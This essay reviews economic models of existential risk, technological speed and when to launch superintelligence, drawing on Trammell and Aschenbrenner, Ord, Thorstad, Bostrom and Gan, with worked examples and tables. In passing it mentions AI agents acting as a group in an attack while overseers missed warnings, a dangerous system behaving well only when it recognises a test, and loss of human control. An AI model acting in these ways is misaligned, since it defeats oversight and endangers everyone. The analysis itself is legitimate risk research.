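This answers much of the complaint about stagnation, since a viatopia could keep growing. The problem of permanence remains, because his list also includes enough stability that no one could easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional and leaves the details to later essays.

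One way to limit the danger is to postpone big decisions in stages. *Why viatopia is important* describes a global constitutional convention that would extend its own deadline whenever it found more questions to consider. If everybody had to agree to end the delay, the convention could last forever, as Hanson fears, but if everybody had to agree to extend it, one impatient country could end it at the first deadline. Requiring a large majority for each extension would stop any single country from prolonging or ending the delay alone, though a majority that liked the arrangement could still renew it indefinitely.

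Leaving philosophy to better minds, as Bostrom suggests, doesn't remove this problem. If those minds are AI systems capable of enforcing a constitution, somebody has to decide what they should enforce before switching them on. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 29*, one reader suggested that a world dictator who wanted to reduce existential risk should slow all of science until philosophy caught up. MacAskill's proposal requires less, because people can agree to keep a decision open without agreeing on the answer.

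## Does going faster shorten the danger or bring it forward?

Going faster can shorten the danger or bring it forward, depending on where the danger comes from. If it comes from technology humanity already has, faster progress means fewer years at risk before people find something safer. If it comes from each new discovery, faster progress brings the same risks sooner, and haste may increase them.

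*Existential Risk and Growth* makes the most detailed case for speed. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*, and call it δ(*A*). The cumulative risk is then

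*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t*.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by year. Take a small step in technology, of size d*A*. If technology advances at speed *s*, the step takes d*A*/*s* years. The risk during the step is the hazard multiplied by the time, or δ(*A*) d*A*/*s*. Adding up all the steps gives

*X* = ∫ (δ(*A*)/*s*) d*A*.

Humanity passes through the same levels at any speed, so only *s* changes. Doubling it halves the time at each level, which halves *X*.

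Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages before it becomes safe. At the present pace, each stage lasts 50 years, and the yearly hazards are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.1%. *X* is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.3), or 74%. At twice the pace, *X* halves to 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to 86%. People living at the time might still think the faster pace had made things worse, because the yearly hazard would jump to 0.4% in year 25 instead of year 50.

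If technology never becomes safe enough, *X* is infinite, and speeding up temporarily can't prevent catastrophe. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level of technology also makes *X* infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

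This argument is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, not how soon. In one version of their model, the hazard never falls to zero. Faster growth can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy by moving it quickly from a fairly safe level to a more dangerous one.

### Would a richer society buy more safety?

The integral gives no reason to expect the danger to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an argument about wealth. They imagine a planner who can reduce the hazard by giving up some of society's consumption, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. In a poor society, people badly need the extra consumption, so the planner accepts the risk. In a rich society, they need it less and have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls as society grows richer, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets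 curve*.

In the December 2024 version, the hazard is proportional to

*A*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>,

where *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps. The number α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly sacrifices lower it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society spends all the gains on safety, *x* halves and people consume as much as before. The hazard changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, so it halves. This works only if β is larger than α. Otherwise the hazard can keep falling only if consumption shrinks towards nothing.

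In this model, long-term survival is possible only if people also want safety, which requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that it does. In their simulation, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

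The 65% isn't a forecast, since they chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see. The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. They acknowledge that this is unappealing and say a small change to the model would remove it.

A more serious problem is that real governments may not act like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. If safety measures don't keep up with technology, the conclusion can reverse.

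Faster growth can make survival less likely if safety improves with time and not with wealth. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology divided by the square of the year, counting the present as year 1. If technology grows like the square root of time, *X*, the total hazard over all time, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows like time to the power 1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and inspectorates may partly work this way, because countries need years to learn to trust them and better computers don't shorten that time much.

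Speeding up AI alone could produce such a mismatch, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up every technology equally, including those that make people safer. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner summarised an earlier version more boldly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." In the later versions, that conclusion depends on more conditions, especially when the danger comes from discovery itself.

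### When the pace itself is dangerous

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! based on the 2024 version, argues that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. In its example, developing AI safely takes ten steps, and completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks.

Going faster reduces the total risk if the danger depends on time. At 0.5% a year, the risk is 9.5% over 20 years but only 2.5% over five. If the danger instead comes from ten steps, each with a 0.5% risk however long it takes, the total is 4.9% at either speed. If hurrying makes each step riskier, the five-year search is more dangerous than the 20-year one.

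In a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that merely bringing experiments forward doesn't change the total risk from them. Faster growth increases that risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The safest pace can then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." State risk is the danger that accumulates while the world stays as it is, and it makes going too slowly dangerous.

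The race model can show both effects. Let *e* be the pace of the search, with *e* = 1 for the pace in the original example. Suppose the result arrives at a rate of 0.05*e* a year and the hazard is 0.001 + 0.004*e*². The 0.001 is there at any pace, while the other part quadruples when the pace doubles. The chance that the result comes first is

0.05*e* / (0.05*e* + 0.001 + 0.004*e*²).

The table compares this with a hazard of 0.001 + 0.004*e*, which rises only in proportion to the pace.

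| Pace *e* | Result first, hazard rising with the square of pace | Result first, hazard rising in proportion to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 89% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 85% | 92% |

When the hazard rises with the square of the pace, *e*, the odds against success are the hazard divided by the arrival rate, or 0.02/*e* + 0.08*e*. As the search speeds up, the first term shrinks because the background hazard has less time to act, while the second term grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at *e* = √(0.001/0.004) = 0.5. If the hazard rises only in proportion to the pace, the second term is a constant 0.08, so going faster always helps, although the chance of success stays below 93%.

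The best pace depends on how dangerous the world is without the search. If this background hazard were four times as high, the best pace would double to 1. If there were no background hazard, slower would always be safer. Two people who agree about how risky the experiments are can therefore disagree about how fast to run them if one is more worried about nuclear war.

#### Does haste multiply the danger?

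Which column is more accurate depends on what happens when many experiments run at once. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents worked as a group and OpenAI's staff missed warnings, which is some evidence for the squared hazard. If a laboratory doubles the number of experiments but not the number of people watching them, each experiment gets half as much attention.

Some safety measures protect against any number of experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same whether one laboratory or twenty could release them. Running experiments at the same time could therefore make them cheaper to protect against, though not where every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates the savings from shared measures, and conclude that the effect of speed on this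 kind of risk is ambiguous.

In one model, stopping completely is the safest choice if the danger comes only from new discoveries. Slowing down without stopping isn't necessarily safer than speeding up, because the world would still eventually run every experiment. A slower pace helps only if people run each experiment more carefully.

### Does speed bring the end forward?

Even if speed doesn't change the total risk, reaching a better life sooner could still be good. In a paper for Forethought, Ord considers what would happen if humanity advanced *all* kinds of progress by one year, so that, for example, everything that would have happened in 2031 happened in 2030.

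The answer depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, such as the year in which the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which may be far higher. But progress may also bring the end forward. Ord's example is a technology that inevitably destroys humanity soon after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year then brings the discovery forward by a year, so humanity loses a year at today's quality of life and gains nothing in return.

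Suppose a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end of humanity's history is worth 10. Advancing progress by a year gains 9 if the date of the end is fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. Advancing progress is then worthwhile on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the date is fixed. Ord doesn't say which case is more likely, but he complains that economists and historians who praise progress rarely consider the question.

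He and Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree less than they seem to. Let *B* be the expected value of the years before humanity reaches some later level of technology, *P* the chance of surviving those years, and *V* the value of everything afterwards. Proceeding normally is worth *B* + *PV*. Jumping straight to the later level is worth *V* if the jump avoids the danger in between, so the jump is better if

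(1 − *P*)*V* > *B*.

The left side is what humanity gains by avoiding the danger, and the right side is what it loses by skipping the years. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and each skipped year is worth 1, the jump is better when *V* is more than 1,000. That is also the number of years humanity could expect to last if the hazard never changed. If the danger comes from the discoveries themselves, the jump doesn't avoid it, so jumping is worth only *PV* and humanity loses *B*, as in Ord's album example.

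Ord says he would be delighted if somebody could argue that progress makes the future longer, though this would be a different case for progress from the usual one. He doubts that protection against natural disasters would be enough, because there is so little natural risk to remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on natural risk, because in their model progress also reduces the risks that people create. If humanity survives those risks, something outside its control will eventually end it, so their best case leads to the fixed end in Ord's argument.

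#### Objections to the one-year shift

One objection to Ord's argument is that the present may be bad enough to be worth skipping. Someone might hold this view if they think that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the value of human lives, and that progress will end factory farming. In the formula, *B* is then negative. The reasoning is consistent, but most advocates of progress couldn't use it because they think life today is good.

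Another is that the effects of anything people do now will fade within a few centuries, so an acceleration today can't change when humanity ends. This is plausible for a project that only helps one country catch up with others, but less so for a shift that brings everything forward at once. Life in the year 3000 will depend mostly on what people have discovered and built by then, and a head start doesn't disappear just because time passes. Random events don't cancel it either, since *B*, *P* and *V* can be averages over all the ways history might go.

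A third objection is that nobody can speed up everything equally. Policies speed up particular technologies, such as vaccines, chips or weapons, and some of these make people safer. Ord accepts that advancing the right kinds of progress might be good even if advancing all of it is bad. But he points out that advancing the remaining kinds would then be even worse than advancing everything. That might justify delaying some science and technology while institutions and moral ideas catch up.

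Defenders of general progress also argue that without new technology, old institutions decay and populations may shrink, which leaves people less able to deal with a disaster. In his paper, Ord doesn't dispute that progress is better than stagnation. But this argument supports keeping some growth, and doesn't show that growth of 5% a year is safer than 2%.

### Will the danger ever fall?

The case for speed is strongest if humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that ends if people survive it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) defines the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

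He shows that if every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r*, the expected value of the future is (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is only four centuries with a 20% risk, and nearly a thousand with a 0.1% risk. The future can therefore be very valuable only if later risk is very low.

Humanity is also unlikely to survive a long dangerous period. At a 20% risk per century, its chance of surviving is 64% for two centuries, 11% for ten and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. This supports going faster if faster progress shortens the period and the risk then falls. Cutting the period from ten centuries to five, for example, would triple the chance of surviving it, to 33%.

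Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that the early version of the model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. For example, consuming less would not make a society safer from an engineered virus.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model survives this criticism. In it, the hazard depends directly on technology, and giving up consumption represents whatever society does to control that hazard, including leaving a technology unused. This answers the objection as he put it, but the model still assumes that β is larger than α, meaning that sacrifices can reduce the danger faster than new technology adds to it. They adopt this assumption because survival would otherwise be impossible, and it isn't based on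 measurements.

The assumption looks reasonable for dangers that take a large industry to create. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon does no harm until somebody builds one, and a government can watch the few places that enrich uranium. The assumption looks weaker for mirror bacteria. If they ever became easy to make, a rich society that spent heavily on safety could still fail to notice one small laboratory making them.

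*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes a different worry, that the risk may be low today and peak later, probably with advanced AI. Going faster would still shorten the time at the peak, but spending more on safety without slowing growth might lower the peak before people reach it.

Suppose today's hazard is 0.05% a year, and the peak will last 30 years with a hazard of 1% a year. The peak adds 0.3 to *X*. Waiting ten years before it adds only 0.005, so the wait lowers *X* overall if safety work in those years reduces the peak's hazard by more than about 1.7%. A 10% reduction would take 0.03 off *X*, six times what the wait added. *Differential technological development*, which means bringing protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones, could achieve this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years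 of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI may be coming soon. If nobody did anything useful during the ten years, the wait would only add to the risk.

### Would superintelligence repair the damage?

Some enthusiasts agree that the race to build superintelligence does harm now, for example through emissions from the power stations that supply data centres. They argue that the harm is worth accepting because a superintelligence will repair it. In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, listed fixing the climate among the things he expected AI to achieve.

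This resembles the argument for crossing a dangerous period quickly. But even if the promised repair were complete, it would only cancel the extra damage, so any net benefit has to come from having the superintelligence sooner.

Suppose that building extra power stations brings superintelligence forward by five years but adds emissions whose total harm equals two years of present climate damage. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives and repairs the climate, the expected gain is half of five years of damage, or 2.5 years. The expected loss is half of the extra harm, or 1 year, because the harm remains only if the repair doesn't happen. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile. If the chance is 20% and hurrying saves only one year, the expected gain is 0.2 years and the expected loss is 1.6 years, so hurrying is not worthwhile. The decision depends on how many years the extra power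 stations save as well as on how capable the superintelligence will be.

Some of the harm is also beyond repair. A machine might remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it couldn't bring back people who had died in heatwaves. If half of the extra harm in the first example were permanent, the expected loss would rise from 1 year to 1.5. Repair would also take more than knowledge. Somebody would have to build and pay for the equipment, and governments would have to agree to use it. A superintelligence might speed up all of this, but people already have ways to reduce emissions that they don't fully use.

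The calculation so far leaves out the danger from the superintelligence itself, which is probably much larger than the harm from the emissions. If hurrying raised the chance that the superintelligence killed everyone by only 0.1 percentage points, that would add eight million expected deaths. To avoid those deaths, its makers would need to be able to control it, and hurrying could leave them less time to learn how.

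## When is it worth waiting, and for how long?

Delaying the launch of a superintelligence is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more danger from the launch than the year of waiting adds. How long to wait depends heavily on which deaths during the wait are counted. With the same launch risk and the same pace of safety work, counting different deaths can change the best choice from launching at once to waiting thirty years.

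### The basic rule

Suppose humanity could launch a superintelligence at any time. The launch risk, *p*, is the chance that the launch kills everyone, and safety work reduces it at a rate of *r* a year. Until the launch, humanity also faces a hazard of *h* a year from other catastrophes. A successful launch ends both dangers.

Now consider waiting a little longer, for a time d*t*. Safety work lowers the launch risk by *rp* d*t*. But there is a chance of *h* d*t* that a catastrophe comes first, and humanity then loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting therefore helps if

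*rp* > *h*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *h* / (*h* + *r*).

So the best plan is to wait until the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*) and then launch. If the risk starts at *p*₀, this takes

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*] years,

or no time at all if the risk is already low enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that the launch risk is 20% now and that safety work reduces it at 10% a year. If the only danger in waiting is an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to the threshold of 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. That takes about 30 years and raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%.

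Someone who cares about the people alive today may also want to count ordinary deaths, since anyone who dies during the wait misses the benefits. If people have 40 years left on average, a constant risk of death would be 2.5% a year. The threshold is then 0.025/0.125, or 20%, so it is best to launch now. With a thirty-year wait, an average person would have only a 47% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

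Damon Binder published a minimal model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same rule, because dividing both sides of the first inequality by 1 − *p* leaves the proportional rise in the chance of a safe launch on one side and *h* on the other.

The rule leaves out the value of life before the launch. It treats someone who dies in year 25 of the wait as having lost everything, even though they lived another 25 years. Including those years changes the second answer from launching now to launching in about three and a half months.

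The 2.5% figure is a bigger problem, because the case for launching immediately in this example depends partly on treating the death rate as a constant 2.5% a year. That gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the first few years. In the world today, 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. With a rate of 0.8%, the threshold is about 7% and the best wait is nearly ten years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

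### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom uses the same simplification in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which takes the person-affecting view. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. He then supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would live about 1,400 more years on average.

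If the only choice is to launch now or never, and the launch kills everybody with probability *x*, launching gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, assuming a successful launch leads to a cure for ageing. If a successful launch gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% risk today if they could have a much smaller one in ten years, so Bostrom also considers when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). In his simplest timing model, it is best to launch once the launch risk has fallen to

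(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This is the basic rule with an adjustment for the years people live before the launch. The table gives waits calculated from the formula.

| Launch risk now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
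| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress can both lead to short waits. If progress is fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough. If it is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. In the third row, people who can remove only 1% of the risk a year do best, by this measure, if they launch immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

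The 1,400-year life expectancy matters less here than in the choice between now and never. If people could expect to live a million years instead, the threshold at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once life expectancy is very long, its exact length hardly affects the best launch date, which depends mainly on how fast the launch becomes safer and how fast people die.

#### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

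Bostrom adds three complications. If the launch risk is 50% now and falls by 10% a year, his formulas give the following results. Each row adds something to the one above.

| Assumption | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
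| People are also averse to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the value of the years people could lose soon. Better lives after the launch shorten the wait. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait too, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, and he uses research in health economics to set how quickly the value falls. Participants in that research answered questions about ordinary lifespans, so their answers are weak evidence about how people would value living for 1,400 years.

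### Why Bostrom favours speed and then a short pause

In the models so far, launch risk falls at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects it to fall fastest just after a system is ready to deploy, because researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He imagines a very productive period of weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace before the system was ready. After that, progress would be very slow.

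Suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system is ready (all the numbers here are invented). For the first four months, the risk falls at a rate of 90% a year, reaching 9.3%. Over the next year it halves to 4.6%, and after that it falls by 10% a year. By the earlier formula, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 1% in the first period, 3.4% in the second, and nearly 19% in the third. The risk stays above the threshold in the first two periods but is far below it in the third, so the best pause lasts sixteen months.

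Bostrom's calculations often give pauses of a few months or a few years. He also finds that reaching this stage sooner can be worthwhile, because each month spent there improves safety more than a month spent beforehand. He uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for arriving quickly and then pausing.

The advice to hurry and then pause at the end depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. If the burst doesn't come, hurrying will have used up years in which people could have made the system safer. The advice also requires whoever has the finished system to hold it back. Bostrom thinks companies or governments may have more control over this pause than over when the technology arrives, but they could still skip it.

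#### What could change the length of the pause

Systems that are nearly ready could make the world more dangerous while people wait, by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by provoking a war. This added danger would shorten the best pause. Bostrom finds that the best pause is only somewhat shorter if the death rate doubles, but shortens more if the rate rises further.

A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make a longer wait worthwhile. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that deaths from ageing will fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a fifty-year wait as would die now in a wait of less than ten years. In the second example of the basic rule, cutting the hazard from 2.5% to 0.25% a year lengthens the best wait from zero to 21 years. Searching for an ageing treatment by slower and safer means is therefore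 one way to reduce the number of deaths while waiting for superintelligence.

Tests could also change the launch date. Bostrom supposes that the launch risk has one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely, and that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk is 50% before any test, about 20% after a pass and about 80% after a failure. A policy for responding to the results is then better than a date fixed in advance. However, if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well during it, as Cohen and colleagues fear, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than in Bostrom's example.

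### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Rules written in a hurry may produce paperwork without reducing the danger. If people ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, they may take the next warning less seriously.

A ban might also lead developers to continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security would shift research into the military. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Enforcing a ban could require so much surveillance that it pushed the world towards totalitarian government.

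Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, while developers hold back their largest systems. AI could then advance abruptly when the pause ends, and people would have had less practice living with weaker systems. Bostrom also mentions recession, political violence and a backlash in which AI companies sideline safety researchers. A short pause might also become permanent. The people in charge when it is due to end might be healthy enough to prefer another delay, and when that delay runs out, a different group might be in the same position.

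Suppose a pause would cut the risk of launching superintelligence from 20% to 5%. If we ignore deaths during the pause and treat never launching as a complete loss, the pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%. A permanent pause is much less bad for people who don't expect to live for centuries either way, or who think humanity can flourish without superintelligence, so they could accept a higher chance of one.

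Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and they don't apply equally to every pause. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its head start for extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy or military control. An international ban with inspections might prevent some of that, but it would be the hardest to lift. He accepts that even an unsuccessful call for a pause could help, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

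### The case for a much longer wait

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom reports that they think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. If they are right, rushing would kill everyone and bring no cures. He adds that they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay and with help from people genetically engineered to be exceptionally intelligent.

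Even Bostrom's timing formula favours a long delay if the assumptions are pessimistic enough. With a 99% launch risk, launching now would give people 14 more years on average, compared with 40 if there were no launch. If safety work removed 10% of the risk a year, the best wait would be about 16 years. If it removed 1% a year, the best wait would be 35 years. If it achieved nothing, it would be best never to launch. So someone who cares only about people alive today could support an indefinite ban, but only if they were very pessimistic about both the launch and safety research.

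#### People who don't exist yet

Counting future people makes a long wait attractive on much less extreme assumptions. Suppose again that the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19%. If people now alive made the fairly small sacrifice of a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the launch risk, and so the chance of extinction, by two thirds to about 6%.

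Bostrom replies that he is working out what follows from one moral view. He leaves the impersonal view to later work and says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. That is a fair limit for a paper, but it means that we can't use the short waits he finds to decide when humanity should launch unless future people count for almost nothing.

#### People's wish that humanity continue

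Even someone who counts only people alive today might object that many of them want humanity to continue after their own deaths, a wish that years of life don't measure. Bostrom considers concern for relatives. An old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but a young person might want an earlier one to save a parent, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out like this, because hardly anybody has an equally strong wish for it to end.

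A 30% chance that everyone dies also has the same value in the model as the certain death of 30% of the population, because, as Bostrom notes, the launch risk can stand for the expected share of people killed. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 30% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. The gamble with extinction is worse in one respect, since it might leave nobody to rebuild. Allowing a risky technology may be morally different from deliberately killing people, as a defender could argue, but expected lifespans don't capture this difference either.

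#### Who agreed to the operation?

A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but a launch would expose everybody, including people who had refused. People would also want different launch dates. Under Bostrom's formula, if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years to live and nearly 13 years for someone with sixty. Launching on the first person's date would impose a 48% risk of death on the second.

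Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing argument that someone who has reached about seventy has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later date. Much of what makes old age unattractive today, he says, is illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. But a formula for weighing people's interests doesn't give anyone the right to risk their lives. A vote might, though the people who lost it would still face the risk.

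Bostrom points out that some people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than his figures. That follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. If a few rulers used the system to dominate everyone else permanently, survival could be worse than the deaths in his model.

### When waiting itself is dangerous

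In most of Bostrom's models, the danger from AI comes from a single launch, so a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) instead assumes that an AI system carries state risk for as long as people operate it, and that each increase in capability adds transition risk. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks by the same proportion.

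The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Both numbers are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months.

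Let *A* be the total hazard still to come, *m* the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* the hazard of running the current system for another month. A short pause is worthwhile if

*mA* > *w*.

Like the basic rule, this weighs the benefit of research against the danger of waiting. At the start of the scenario *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the total hazard. By month 16 an ordinary pause adds to the risk, because the current system is so dangerous and so little development remains for research to make safer.

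A year-long pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, so Gan tests what happens if stronger systems make safety research more productive. Even if it becomes three times as productive by the end, pausing at the start is still best. A much later pause is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as systems advance. The best time to start is then month 9, but this only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

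The disagreement comes mostly from what each model assumes about a powerful system that nobody has fully deployed. A late pause gives researchers the best evidence if they can keep the system contained, but if it is already dangerous to run, they should do as much as possible before building it.

The large benefit of an early pause is also partly an assumption of Gan's model. To set the productivity of safety research, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats those rules as a year-long pause. The calculations depend on that judgment, so they can't confirm it.

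#### If safety research achieves nothing

If safety research were useless, a permanent cap on the share of computing power used to improve AI would increase the danger, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous system. Gan considers a rule that reserves minimum shares for customers and safety research and extends the 18 months to 30. If the research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

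A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so the developer resumes with far more of it and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. Bostrom fears this same abrupt catch-up, but it helps in the model because the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If hurrying made each advance more dangerous, the pause could have no benefit or even raise the risk.

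#### Can a regulator limit both the danger and the delay?

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling without letting development fall more than a year behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so no plan can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

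One workable plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the original development path. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, the developer can keep the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, Gan doesn't establish whether any plan works.

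#### More safety without a delay

A developer could also move computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares this with taking the computing power from research that makes AI more capable. Suppose customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months. If the developer concentrates the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Also allowing the developer to slow down improves the result by less than one percentage point.

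With a larger budget for lost services, taking some of the computing power from capability research sacrifices less than delay does. The same can be true if customers wouldn't get most of the computing power once development finished, because finishing sooner is then worth less to them. Delay is therefore one way to improve safety, and it may not be the best one at moderate budgets. But an unhurried developer that left a 51% chance of catastrophe would still want to wait longer under most of the models in this section.

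### Which numbers decide the answer

Changing one input to the basic rule at a time shows how much each matters. The starting values are a launch risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a hazard of 0.1% a year, which give a wait of 30 years.

| What changes | Low value | Best wait | High value | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch risk now | 5% | 16 years | 75% | 43 years |
| Safety progress a year | 1% | 79 years | 50% | 9 years |
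| Hazard while waiting, a year | 0.01% | 53 years | 2.5% | Launch now |

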